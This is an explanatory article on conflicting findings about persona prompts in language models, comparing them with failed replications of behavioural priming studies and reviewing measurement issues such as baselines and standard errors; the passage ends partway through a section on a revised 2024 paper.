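# Why studies of persona prompting disagree, and what failed replications of priming teach

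## What persona prompts and priming are, and how an effect is measured

A persona prompt, or role prompt, assigns a language model an identity, occupation or character before the model does a task, as in "You are an expert mathematician". Researchers have variously reported that these prompts raise a model's accuracy by ten percentage points, change nothing, or do harm.

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, 2023) reported a gain when they told an early ChatGPT model to act as a mathematics teacher. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, 2023) tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found no such gain. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, 2026) found that expert personas made models less accurate on the benchmark from which those questions came. *Prompt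 Governance?* (2026), a review of the wider literature on the standing instructions that developers give a model, shows the same split. It cites studies that report gains, others that found no measurable effect, and work that names personas as a possible cause of worse performance. Whether these findings contradict one another depends on what each team added to the prompt and what it compared the result with.

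### Where a persona goes, and three kinds of persona

The text that a chat model receives usually has two parts. The application's developer writes the system prompt, which comes first and applies to the whole conversation. The user writes the user prompt, typically a question or request. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide calls the first part the "developer message", gives it priority over user messages, and compares the two to a programming function and its arguments. Google Cloud's *Use system instructions* lists defining a persona or role as the first use for a system prompt, and OpenAI's *Prompting* advises developers to keep role guidance in the system prompt and task details in the user message.

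Not all researchers follow that layout. Zheng and colleagues put a single sentence, "You are a/an" plus the role, before the question. Kong and colleagues described the role in a user message, had the model reply in character several times, picked the most immersive reply, and placed the message and that reply before every question. Hu and colleagues tried both positions, with persona descriptions of three lengths. All of these methods are called persona prompting, though a single sentence and a rehearsed dialogue are rather different inputs.

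The content of the persona varies too. A matched expert has knowledge that fits the task. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) placed "You are an expert in biology" before biology questions. They also had a model invent an expert for each question at three levels of specificity, such as an expert in history, in ancient history, or in Minoan civilization.

The same team tested personas with an irrelevant attribute, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", using twelve names and six colours. These attributes should not affect the answer to, for example, a chemistry question. If accuracy changes, the size of the change shows how strongly the model reacts to text that is irrelevant to the task.

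A behavioural role describes a way of acting instead of a field of knowledge. Hu and colleagues used four: a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful persona and a compliant one. The safety monitor is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, so a test of it has to count refusals. A score on a history exam would be weak evidence of whether it works.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that developers should want a model to perform at least as well with an expert persona as with none, and an irrelevant persona to make no difference. Most earlier work had only described how scores varied by persona.

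### What developers advise

Personas are standard advice in AI companies' prompting guides. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, has a section headed "Give Claude a role", with the sample system prompt "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." OpenAI suggests opening a developer message with an "Identity" section, and one of its sample prompts begins "You are a world class web developer". Google Cloud's *Prompt design strategies* lists the persona as optional, but its sample template starts with a blank for one and suggests "math teacher" or "automotive expert". Grow with Google's *Prompting best practices* (2026), written for the general public, builds a prompt from persona, context, format and task.

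Anthropic has changed the benefits it claims for role prompting. An older page, *System prompts*, called it "the most powerful way to use system prompts" and listed enhanced accuracy in legal and financial work as its first benefit. The section on roles in the current guide says a role focuses "behavior and tone" and does not mention accuracy. Google Cloud also connects personas with style and tone. OpenAI comes closer to a claim about performance, listing defining the agent's role among the practices that make prompts for coding most effective. None of these pages reports a measured score to support its advice.

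### From answers to a persona effect

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers. Zheng and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to the natural sciences. Researchers send each question to the model, extract the final answer from the reply, and compare it with the answer key. They often extract the answer with a program that searches for a set pattern of characters. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

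An accuracy with a persona means little by itself. It needs a no-persona baseline: the same model on the same task with the persona text left out. The persona effect is then a subtraction:

persona effect = accuracy with the persona − accuracy of the no-persona baseline

A positive result means the model did better with the persona. The same subtraction works for other scores, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses or the marks a judge gives an essay. Whether a persona appears to help can depend on the score. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), a comparison on 1,140 open-ended questions, found only small overall differences, but expert roles made the answers seem more expert and less readable.

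The baseline must use the same task as the persona prompt, a requirement that is easy to violate. Anthropic's older page uses a software contract to show the value of a role. Without a role, the sample reply describes the agreement as standard. With the model cast as the general counsel of a large technology company, the reply strongly advises against signing. But the second prompt also includes the fact that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure, and a request for a professional opinion. Even a lawyer might answer differently after learning what the software is for, so the example cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the extra information.

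Published research has had similar gaps. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Some had no baseline, and one passed the persona's answers through a stronger model before scoring them. A more recent paper, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), takes requests in which real users had assigned a persona and runs each task with and without it.

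Even a proper baseline leaves an ambiguity, because "You are a helpful assistant" is a persona of sorts. Zheng and colleagues cite it as part of ChatGPT's default system prompt. Researchers who report a baseline "without a persona" need to say whether their prompt included a line like that.

### Percentage points, standard error and significance

Suppose that a model answers 200 questions, the size of the smallest of the 27 tasks that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used. It gets 120 right without a persona and 126 with one. Accuracy rises from 60% to 63%, and the persona effect is three percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages. (One could also call this a gain of 5%, because 126 is 5% more than 120, and that is why the unit needs stating.)

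Six extra correct answers may be luck. With a different 200 questions of the same kind, both scores would have come out a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that arises from chance. For an accuracy p on n questions it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about four points for a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. In the example above, the standard error is 3.5 points for the baseline and 3.4 for the persona. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.9 points.

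The estimate is three points, with a standard error larger than the estimate. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, here from roughly −6.5 to +12.5 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95 times in 100. This one is consistent with every result in the dispute, whether the persona does harm, has no effect or adds ten points.

A significance test expresses the same information as a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the persona had no effect. In the example, the p-value is about 0.54, so chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more, in either direction, more than half the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, the threshold that Luz de Araujo and colleagues apply. A non-significant result does not show that the effect is zero.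 With 200 questions, the result would usually not be statistically significant even if there were a real effect of three points.

Both prompts are tested on the same questions, but the calculation above treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets. A question that is hard without a persona is usually hard with one, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the standard error from the difference in scores on each question, which usually makes it smaller. The paper also observes that most ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks still lack error bars.

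The model itself is a second source of chance. A language model normally picks each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can give a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Kong and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and colleagues removed this randomness by setting the "temperature", which controls it, to zero. Their scores should then be the same on a second run, but they still depend partly on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. In slides on prompting its Gemini models, Google warns developers not to "be tricked by small samples or noise."

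### Priming and replication

In psychology, priming is the influence of one stimulus on the response to a later one. In semantic priming, a modest form of the effect, people recognise the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor" than after reading "bread". In a common test, a participant sees a string of letters and presses a key to say whether it is a word, while a computer records the response time. The usual explanation is that reading "doctor" partly activates related ideas in memory, so "nurse" needs less further activation. Semantic priming is well established and has been found across languages.

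Behavioural priming, or social priming, is the much bigger claim that incidental exposure to an idea changes what people later do, without their being aware of it. In a 1996 study, for example, students walked more slowly after working with words about old age. The two kinds of priming share a name and some theory, but good evidence that a word can speed up the reading of the next word by a fraction of a second does little to show that it can also change how someone walks.

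To find out whether such a result is real, other researchers try to replicate it. A direct replication follows the original method as closely as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method, for instance with other words and another behaviour. A failed direct replication with enough participants casts serious doubt on the original result. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret, since the idea may be wrong or the new method may have been unsuitable.

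Both terms also apply to language models. A direct replication of a persona study needs the same prompts, questions, scoring and model version. The version matters because, as OpenAI warns developers, even snapshots within one model family can give different results. Often nobody can match the version. Of the 21 papers that Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed, 15 tested only OpenAI models, many without specifying which. In the conflict described at the start, Zheng and colleagues used other models, other questions and a much shorter prompt than Kong and colleagues. Their study was at most a conceptual replication, and its null result doesn't settle whether the original gain was a fluke or depended on something that had changed.

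Persona prompting and priming are compared here because studies of both test whether a short cue changes later performance, and both fields began with striking results from small tests. Early priming studies tested a few dozen students, and early persona studies used a benchmark of a few hundred questions. Developers have even borrowed the word. An older page, Anthropic's *Prompt engineering*, advised users to "prime" Claude to take on a role. The methods are similar, but the mechanisms differ. A persona prompt is an open instruction, while a behavioural prime is supposed to work unnoticed, so the failure of a priming study is no evidence that personas fail. Psychologists' experience of checking their results is still relevant to persona research. By the time the first persona studies of ChatGPT appeared, they had spent about a decade finding out which priming results could be repeated and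 why the others had looked convincing.

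## How behavioural priming failed to replicate

### The corridor experiment

Behavioural priming research took its pattern from a study in which students walked more slowly after reading words about old age. In 1996 the psychologists Bargh, Chen and Burrows gave 30 students at New York University what they described as a test of language proficiency. Each of its 30 items was a jumble of five words, from which the student had to make a four-word sentence. In one version, many of the items contained a word that Americans associate with old people, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" or "grey". The other version used neutral words instead, such as "thirsty" and "clean". The team left out every reference to slowness so that any slowing would have to come from the stereotype of old people.

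When a student had finished, the experimenter pointed the way to the lift. An assistant in the corridor, pretending to wait for a professor, timed the student's walk over 9.75 metres with a hidden stopwatch. Students who had worked with the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. The team repeated the experiment with 30 new students and got almost the same result, 8.20 seconds against 7.23.

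Both differences were statistically significant, but neither was estimated precisely. The paper's test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.34 and 0.45 seconds, so the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 seconds in the first experiment and from just above zero to 1.9 seconds in the second.

Bargh and colleagues wanted to show that the words affected students' behaviour without their knowledge. They gave the word task to 19 other students and questioned them straight afterwards. Only one had noticed a connection with old age, and that student could not say how it might affect anyone's behaviour. A further 33 students rated their mood after the task, and the old-age words had not made them sadder.

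The paper contained two other tests of the same idea. In the first, 34 students unscrambled words about rudeness, words about politeness or neutral words, and then had to wait while the experimenter talked to somebody else. Those given rude words interrupted after an average of 326 seconds, compared with 519 for neutral words and 558 for polite ones. But 21 of the 34 never interrupted in the ten minutes allowed, so the averages depended on the other 13. In the second, 41 students who were not African American did a dull computer task while the screen flashed photographs of young men's faces too briefly for the students to see. When the computer appeared to lose their work, those shown Black faces reacted with more hostility than those shown white ones.

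### Infrared sensors and the experimenter's expectations

In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the corridor experiment in Brussels. They knew of only two earlier replications, neither exact. They tested 120 students, twice as many as both walking experiments combined, and translated the words into French or found French equivalents. They timed the walk with two hidden infrared sensors, 9.75 metres apart, instead of a stopwatch. The four experimenters knew nothing of the original study, followed a strict script, and handed over the word task in an envelope so they would not see which version it was.

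Students given the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. With 60 students in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.3 seconds, ignoring the team's adjustment for how fast each student had walked in. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 0.7 seconds faster to 0.5 seconds slower, well short of the full-second slowdown found in 1996.

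This null result doesn't explain where the original effect came from. Doyen and colleagues suspected that the experimenters' expectations had played a part, so they manipulated those expectations in a second experiment. They recruited ten experimenters to test 50 new students. In a one-hour briefing, they told half of them that the old-age words would make students walk more slowly, and the other half that the words would make students walk faster. Each experimenter's first "student" was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. The experimenters also knew which version of the task each student had received. They timed the walks by stopwatch because the team had told them that the sensors were still unreliable, though the sensors were recording throughout.

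| What the experimenter expected of students with old-age words | Timing | Old-age words (seconds) | Neutral words (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Slower walking | Infrared | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |
| Faster walking | Infrared | 6.07 | 6.01 |

When the experimenters expected slow walking, students given the old-age words walked 0.43 seconds slower, as measured by the sensors. When the experimenters expected fast walking, their stopwatches showed these students to be 0.63 seconds faster. The sensors showed almost no difference, so the stopwatch result came from the experimenters stopping the watch at the wrong moment.

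The second experiment matters more than the first because it showed that the experimenters' expectations changed both how the students walked and how the experimenters timed them. A laboratory that had only stopwatches could have found the 1996 effect or its opposite, depending on what someone had told the experimenters to expect.

The experimenter's expectations may have produced the original result, but this is unproven. Doyen and colleagues wrote that the 1996 paper reported no precautions to keep the experimenter who gave out the task from knowing the student's group. The paper does report that he packed the tasks in advance and picked packets at random. But he came back into the room once the student had finished, and the Brussels team found that a single glance at the sheet could reveal which version it was.

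The experiment also leaves it unclear whether the words had any effect. Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the expectation worked together, because when experimenters expected fast walking, students given the old-age words walked no faster than the others. But every experimenter knew which words each student had received, so when they expected slow walking, that expectation alone could have produced the whole difference. Separating the two effects would require misinforming some experimenters about which words the students had received. The experiment also had only 50 students across four conditions, so its finding needs to be replicated.

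FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, maintains an online atlas of replications. Its entry for the 1996 paper, *Automaticity of social behavior*, lists two attempts to replicate it, this one and another by Pashler and colleagues in 2011, and records both as failures.

### Kahneman's letter and Bargh's replies

Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate, had featured Bargh's work prominently in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In 2012 he wrote an open letter to priming researchers in which he called their field a "poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research" and urged them to check how robust their findings were. In 2017 he admitted that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants. By 2022 he was calling behavioural priming research "effectively dead".

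Bargh did not accept that the failures counted against him, arguing that priming effects are sensitive to context and that the replicators had departed from his methods. Others suggested that some of the French words used in Brussels were too rare to work as primes. No preregistered study has yet confirmed any of these explanations. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology No 140* (2018), a post on a blog critical of the field, calls Bargh's attitude "stoic defiance" and notes that his 2017 book about his work did not mention the failed replications.

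### Professor priming

A different priming effect is much closer to persona prompting. In *The relation between perception and behavior* (1998), Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported four experiments on general knowledge. People did better on a quiz after thinking about professors or intelligence, and worse after thinking about football hooligans or stupidity. Longer priming had a larger effect, which did not appear to fade. In the best-known experiment, the professor group scored 13 percentage points higher than the hooligan group, or 2.6 more questions out of 20.

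*Priming Intelligent Behavior* (Shanks, Newell and colleagues, 2013) reports nine experiments, with 475 people in total, that tested for this effect using the original procedures and several variants. None showed it. Paying people for correct answers did raise their scores, so the null results were not due to quizzes on which nobody could improve.

The decisive test came after Dijksterhuis answered a public call for researchers willing to have their own work replicated. He and two colleagues first reran the experiment twice to check that the procedure still worked. They found an overall difference of only two to three points, all of it among men, who showed gains of 9.3 and 7.6 points while women showed none. One study included 37 men and the other 59.

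*Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) then covered 40 laboratories in 19 countries, all following a protocol that Dijksterhuis helped to develop. Each laboratory registered its sample size and stopping rule in advance. The organisers wrote the analysis code before any data existed, and a computer assigned students to groups so that the experimenter could not know which group a student was in. The main analysis included the 23 laboratories that had recruited enough men and women, with a total of 4,493 students.

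The students spent five minutes writing about themselves in a role. The instruction began "Imagine that you are a typical university professor" for half of them and named a soccer hooligan for the other half. All of them then answered 30 trivia questions, supposedly for an unrelated project. The "professors" scored 0.14 percentage points higher than the "hooligans" (95% confidence interval −0.71 to 1.00). That interval excludes the 13-point difference in the original study and the two or three points from Dijksterhuis's own repeats. The difference was 0.01 points among men and 0.02 among women.

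Results from individual laboratories ranged from almost five points in favour of the hooligans to just over four in favour of the professors. This spread was no wider than expected by chance, although several of the results might have looked like a discovery on their own. Only two laboratories had an interval that excluded zero, and in both the hooligans did better.

Part of the effect seemed to remain in one analysis. Nearly two-thirds of the students said afterwards that the writing task and the quiz could be linked. When O'Donnell and colleagues excluded everyone who suspected a link or thought the writing had affected their score, the remaining students in the professor group scored 2.3 points higher than the comparison group, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.9. They treated this result as exploratory, and in the full set of 40 laboratories the difference shrank to 1.2 points, with an interval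 that included zero.

Random assignment had made the two groups comparable, but the exclusions undid that. They depended on questions about a link, which the students answered after the quiz, and the two groups answered differently. About 29% of the professor group remained, compared with 39% of the hooligan group. The 2.3-point difference could therefore reflect which students remained rather than what they had written.

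### Money primes and the wider record

Money priming followed a similar course. According to *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, Vohs, Mead and Goode reported in 2006 that people subtly reminded of money worked harder on difficult tasks and became less willing to help others. A later project, Many Labs, tested a different money prime, a faint picture of banknotes behind the instructions, on more than 6,000 people and found no effect on their social attitudes. Rohrer, Pashler and Harris returned to the 2006 paper in 2019, and *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) cites their work among the failures to replicate important priming findings despite large samples and very similar procedures.

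Bargh took the jumbled-sentence task from a 1979 study in which people who unscrambled hostile phrases later judged a stranger as more hostile. In 2018, many laboratories followed the 1979 methods and found an effect close to zero.

A hand-picked list of failures can mislead, so Mac Giolla and colleagues searched for every close, or direct, replication of a behavioural priming finding. They found 70, which tested 49 different findings. The replications had 30,372 participants in total, compared with 3,087 in the original studies.

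All 49 original reports claimed a significant effect, but 12 of the 70 replications found a significant effect in the same direction. Mac Giolla and colleagues measured the size of the effects with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The average d fell from 0.72 in the original studies to 0.14 in the replications.

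What best predicted success was who had done the work:

| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

Even if none of these effects existed, about one in 40 tests would be significant in the predicted direction by chance. Among 52 independent replications, that would produce one or two successes on average, and there would be about a one in four chance of getting none. The independent results therefore look much as they would if the effects did not exist.

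The teams may have got different results because the original authors have skills that others lack, as some defenders of priming have argued. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, so the skill would have to be very rare. The effects may also depend on conditions that only the original laboratories happened to reproduce, but then all 52 independent attempts must have missed them.

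A third possible explanation is that the original authors had more freedom to arrive at the answer they expected. Of the 70 replications, 27 were preregistered, but only one of the 12 successful ones was. The successful replications were also smaller, with a median of 60 participants compared with 132 for the failures. If the effects were real, larger studies should have detected them more often. These patterns fit this explanation better than the other two, though they cannot show what happened in any particular laboratory. Mac Giolla and colleagues also cite correspondence in which Dijksterhuis discussed questionable research practices, such as leaving out results that did not fit, as a reason many priming effects may not replicate.

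The survey has limits. Replicators may have picked findings that they already doubted, and independent teams had tested only 35 of the 49 findings. Mac Giolla and colleagues also left out experiments that tested the same person both with and without the prime. A large 2023 meta-analysis, which pooled mostly original studies, concluded instead that the priming effect is real. The choice between these conclusions depends largely on how much selective publication has distorted the studies in the meta-analysis.

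A successful conceptual replication also can't make up for a failed direct one. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* reports two unsuccessful attempts to improve people's performance with words about achievement, and warns that relying on conceptual replications may make publication bias worse. A researcher can publish the result if a new method produces the effect, but can blame the method if it doesn't, leaving the original claim unchallenged.

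### Why semantic priming held up

Semantic priming continued to replicate through the same period of scrutiny. Researchers first reported the effect in 1971 and have found it many times since. Most of the early evidence came from small samples and a few languages, but a recent study of more than 20,000 participants across 19 languages also found the effect.

One reason is that the cue and the response involve related words and occur within about a second of each other. In the corridor experiment, reading "bingo" had to activate the idea of old people, which had to activate the idea of slowness, which had to change the student's own walk some time later. Shanks and colleagues observe that word priming typically generalises very little, and that unconscious influences, if they occur at all, are extremely brief. The claim that thinking about professors for a few minutes could improve performance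 on a whole quiz assumed a much broader and longer-lasting effect.

The other reason is the design. In a typical semantic priming experiment, each person responds to many related and unrelated pairs, so a slow reader is slow in both conditions and the comparison is unaffected. Bargh and colleagues timed each of 30 students only once, so differences in height, hurry and usual walking pace could affect the comparison. A semantic priming experiment can therefore easily detect a real effect of a few hundredths of a second, while even a one-second difference between Bargh's groups is hard to trust.

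### What carries over to language models

Persona research can easily use the better of those two designs. A student cannot unread the old-age words, but a model can answer the same question with and without a persona in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other. Researchers can also collect many answers from a model. The 23 laboratories in the professor study collected about 135,000 answers, while Zheng and colleagues needed about 390,000 to test each role on every question with a single model.

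Many answers from one model are weaker evidence than the same number from separate people. Each new student in a priming study is another person sampled from the population. Rerunning a model on the same prompt at temperature zero only shows that the software works, and adds no evidence about the persona. Asking more questions does add evidence, but only about that model. To make a claim about language models in general, a researcher has to test several of them, much as O'Donnell and colleagues needed more than one laboratory.

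In practice, some experiments also cannot be repeated exactly. Researchers can no longer test the students of the 1990s, and O'Donnell and colleagues acknowledge that hooligans and professors may mean something different to later students. A language model can be preserved perfectly if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But if the developer only offers access over the internet and then retires the model, nobody can repeat the experiment.

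A large part of the priming debate was about whether participants had guessed the experiment's purpose, which would have been a problem for Bargh's claim. That question has little bearing on persona prompts, because they are open instructions that the model is supposed to act on.

Professor priming is the hardest case to classify, because its instruction to imagine being a professor reads almost exactly like a persona prompt. But the students believed that the role had ended before the quiz began, whereas a persona normally stays in force while the model answers. A persona may also change the length of the answer or how the model works through the problem. The human result does show that plausibility is weak evidence for an effect. Many psychologists found it plausible that thinking like a professor would improve people's scores, but there was almost no effect among 4,493 students.

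The lesson about expectations applies only partly to language models. No experimenter is in the room to influence the model's behaviour, and a program that checks multiple-choice answers against a key has no expectations to bias it, just as the infrared sensors had none. But when a person or another model judges an essay, expectations can affect the score, as they could with the stopwatch. A judge who can see that the writer was told to be an expert may find more expertise in the text. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the persona from the judge, although the style of the answer may still give it away.

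Expectations can also bias a study before the first question is asked, if a researcher who believes in personas spends an afternoon improving the expert prompt and leaves the baseline as it was. Hiding the condition from the judge doesn't prevent this. An independent team can check for it by running the published prompts on new questions and putting equal effort into its own baseline. In psychology, a check of this kind took 23 laboratories and several thousand students, but one researcher can do it in a day if the model is still available.

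## Conflicting reports on whether personas raise accuracy

The dispute began in the second half of 2023, when two teams reported that giving language models a role made them more accurate. One team reversed its conclusion in 2024. Later tests of expert prompts have mostly found small gains, no gains, or losses.

### Twelve tests of ChatGPT

In August 2023, Kong and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT called gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 on twelve sets of reasoning questions. Six sets contained arithmetic and algebra word problems, including AQuA, which has 254 questions with five options each. Two tested common sense. The other four were puzzles: joining the last letters of several words, working out which side of a coin faces up after a series of possible flips, calculating dates, and tracking who holds which object after several swaps.

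The team thought a model would perform better the more deeply it was immersed in its role, so they used two rounds of dialogue, the rehearsed exchange and then the question. For arithmetic, the user's message described ChatGPT as an excellent maths teacher and the user as one of its students, and the fixed reply promised clear explanations. All six sets of arithmetic problems had the same exchange, while each puzzle had its own role, such as the coin in the coin puzzle.

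They compared the results with a no-persona baseline and with a well-known alternative, adding "Let's think step by step" after the question.

| Test | Questions | Baseline (%) | "Step by step" (%) | Role (%) | Persona effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 500 | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 | +60.4 |
| Coin flips | 500 | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 | +34.2 |
| Swapped objects | 750 | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 | +29.0 |
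| AQuA | 254 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 | +10.3 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 1,000 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 | +8.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 | +2.7 |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 395 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 91.1 | +2.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 1,319 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 | +2.2 |
| Dates | 369 | 67.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 | +2.1 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 2,290 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 | +1.0 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 508 | 98.2 | 96.9 | 98.0 | −0.2 |
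| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 600 | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.0 | −0.3 |

Accuracy rose on ten of the twelve tests. On the other two, ChatGPT already got more than 97% right, so it had little room to improve. The three largest gains came on the three puzzles where ChatGPT, without a persona, showed little or no reasoning. On the nine tests where it already wrote out its reasoning, the median gain was 2.2 points.

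The paper's abstract gives two examples, AQuA and the last-letter puzzle, and these have shaped how others describe the result. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a study of bias in AI-written code, says that role-playing can raise accuracy by "10-60%" on certain tasks, a range whose two ends match those examples. The effect was smaller than ten points on eight of the earlier paper's twelve tests.

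### Four versions of the maths teacher

To find the best form of prompt, Kong and colleagues tried four versions on AQuA, each meant to be more immersive than the one before:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers out of 254 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 53.5 | 136 |
| "You are a math teacher", then the question | 57.1 | 145 |
| An "excellent" teacher who always teaches correctly, with the user as a student | 60.2 | 153 |
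| The same, plus a reply in character | 61.4 | 156 |
| The same, with one more enthusiastic sentence in the reply | 63.8 | 162 |

The scores rise in the predicted order, but the steps are small. The last two prompts differ by a single sentence, in which the teacher proposes to "dive into the world of mathematics", and their accuracy differs by six questions. That is too few to conclude that the sentence deepened the model's immersion. The team also chose the prompt by its score on the same 254 questions used for the headline result, so the 63.8% is probably slightly too high. The plainest version of the role, which is closest to what most users would write, gained 3.6 points.

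Kong and colleagues used the last-letter puzzle to check whether longer prompts alone could explain the gains. With the role message but no reply, accuracy was 60.8%. They then added bland replies of three lengths, which offered help without mentioning teaching or the puzzle. Accuracy rose to between 69.4% and 75.6%, and the longest reply did not do best. The reply they had chosen as the most immersive reached 84.2%, although it was shorter than any of the bland ones. They concluded that immersion mattered, not length.

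Length seems to be a poor explanation. But the highest-scoring reply was also the only one that mentioned the task of creating words from last letters. A shorter reply in which the teacher only invited a question scored 74.2%, about the same as the bland ones. The extra ten points could therefore come from restating the task.

Some of the other roles also contained instructions. For the puzzle about swapped objects, the prompt told ChatGPT to be a recorder who would "fully record the whole process". A model that follows this instruction will write down every swap, with or without the recorder role. The 29-point gain on that puzzle is therefore only weak evidence that the role itself raised accuracy, though it is evidence that the prompt as a whole worked.

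### The claim that roles trigger step-by-step reasoning

Kong and colleagues proposed that a role works as an "implicit" trigger for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer and can use the result of each step in the next. Kojima and colleagues had shown in 2022 that the single sentence "Let's think step by step" could produce such reasoning and raise accuracy.

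The explanation fits the three puzzles with the largest gains. When asked to join the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian", ChatGPT without a persona answered "saznln". When given the role of a teacher, it listed the four names, wrote the last letter beside each, and correctly answered "sann". Asking directly for step-by-step reasoning also brought large gains on all three puzzles, and larger gains than the role on two of them.

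A rival explanation is that an expert role gives the model better access to expert knowledge. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), a paper on training models to keep their personas, describes this as the intuition behind persona prompting, with the role activating a more relevant part of what the model has learned. Kong and colleagues tested eight roles on two sets of arithmetic problems, and their results do not fit this explanation well.

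| Role | AQuA (%) | SVAMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |
| No persona | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Maths beginner | 45.3 | 72.9 |

On AQuA, the mathematician answered one more question correctly than the police officer or the farmer. On SVAMP, the mathematician and the police officer had the same score. The farmer's prompt spoke of crop cultivation and a well-run farm, so whatever raised the farmer's accuracy by six points on algebra, it was hardly mathematical expertise. (The two worst roles are less informative. Their prompts told the model that it made mistakes in maths, and it made more of them.)

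This result suggests that the useful roles had something in common, perhaps that they led to more careful or longer reasoning. But the paper's evidence for this is incomplete. ChatGPT already reasoned step by step on both sets of problems without a persona, so the persona could not have triggered it. Asking directly for step-by-step reasoning gained one question on AQuA and one point on SVAMP. Kong and colleagues answer that a role produces a more effective chain of thought than the direct request does. This differs from their original claim, and they support it with sample answers but did not report answer lengths, the number of steps or where errors occurred.

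The doctor persona's result is also hard to explain. On SVAMP, the doctor prompt scored slightly below the baseline, while the writer prompt, whose role is no more relevant to arithmetic, scored almost seven points above the baseline. If assigning a role generally encouraged reasoning, both prompts should have helped. The wording of each prompt may matter more than the kind of role it assigns.

The researchers also had ChatGPT answer each question ten times with some randomness and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy under every prompt, but it helped the other prompts more than the role prompt. The persona effect on AQuA shrank from 10.3 points to 7.1, and the role prompt's lead over the step-by-step request on the last-letter puzzle shrank from 31 points to 3.4. Much of that last-letter lead had evidently come from errors that ChatGPT did not make consistently, and taking the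 most common answer removes those errors without a persona.

Kong and colleagues also tried their method on two open-weight models, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Vicuna (33 billion). The role prompt did better in eight of nine comparisons, so the result is probably not specific to ChatGPT. But the largest gain was seven points. On the last-letter puzzle, where ChatGPT had gained 60 points, Llama 2 rose from 18.8% to 25.8% and Vicuna from 2.2% to 5.2%.

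If personas help mainly by making a model write out its reasoning, they should do little for a model that already does so and nothing for one that must answer immediately. If they help by activating knowledge, they should improve even immediate answers.

### One paper, two conclusions

In November 2023, Zheng, Pei and Jurgens posted the paper *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* They tested three models and reported that adding roles improved performance by at least 20%. Roles taken from personal relationships, such as "friend", did better than the usual "helpful assistant".

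In October 2024 Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a new version, which had two more authors and a title stating the opposite, that personas in system prompts "do not improve" performance. This version appeared the following month in the proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, and is the source of the null result described at the start. None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy over the baseline. Most made no significant difference, and they warned that a persona could do harm in some situations.

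At least three things had changed, the first being the models. The new version covered nine models from four families with public weights: Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The original paper could not have included Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, which came out in 2024.

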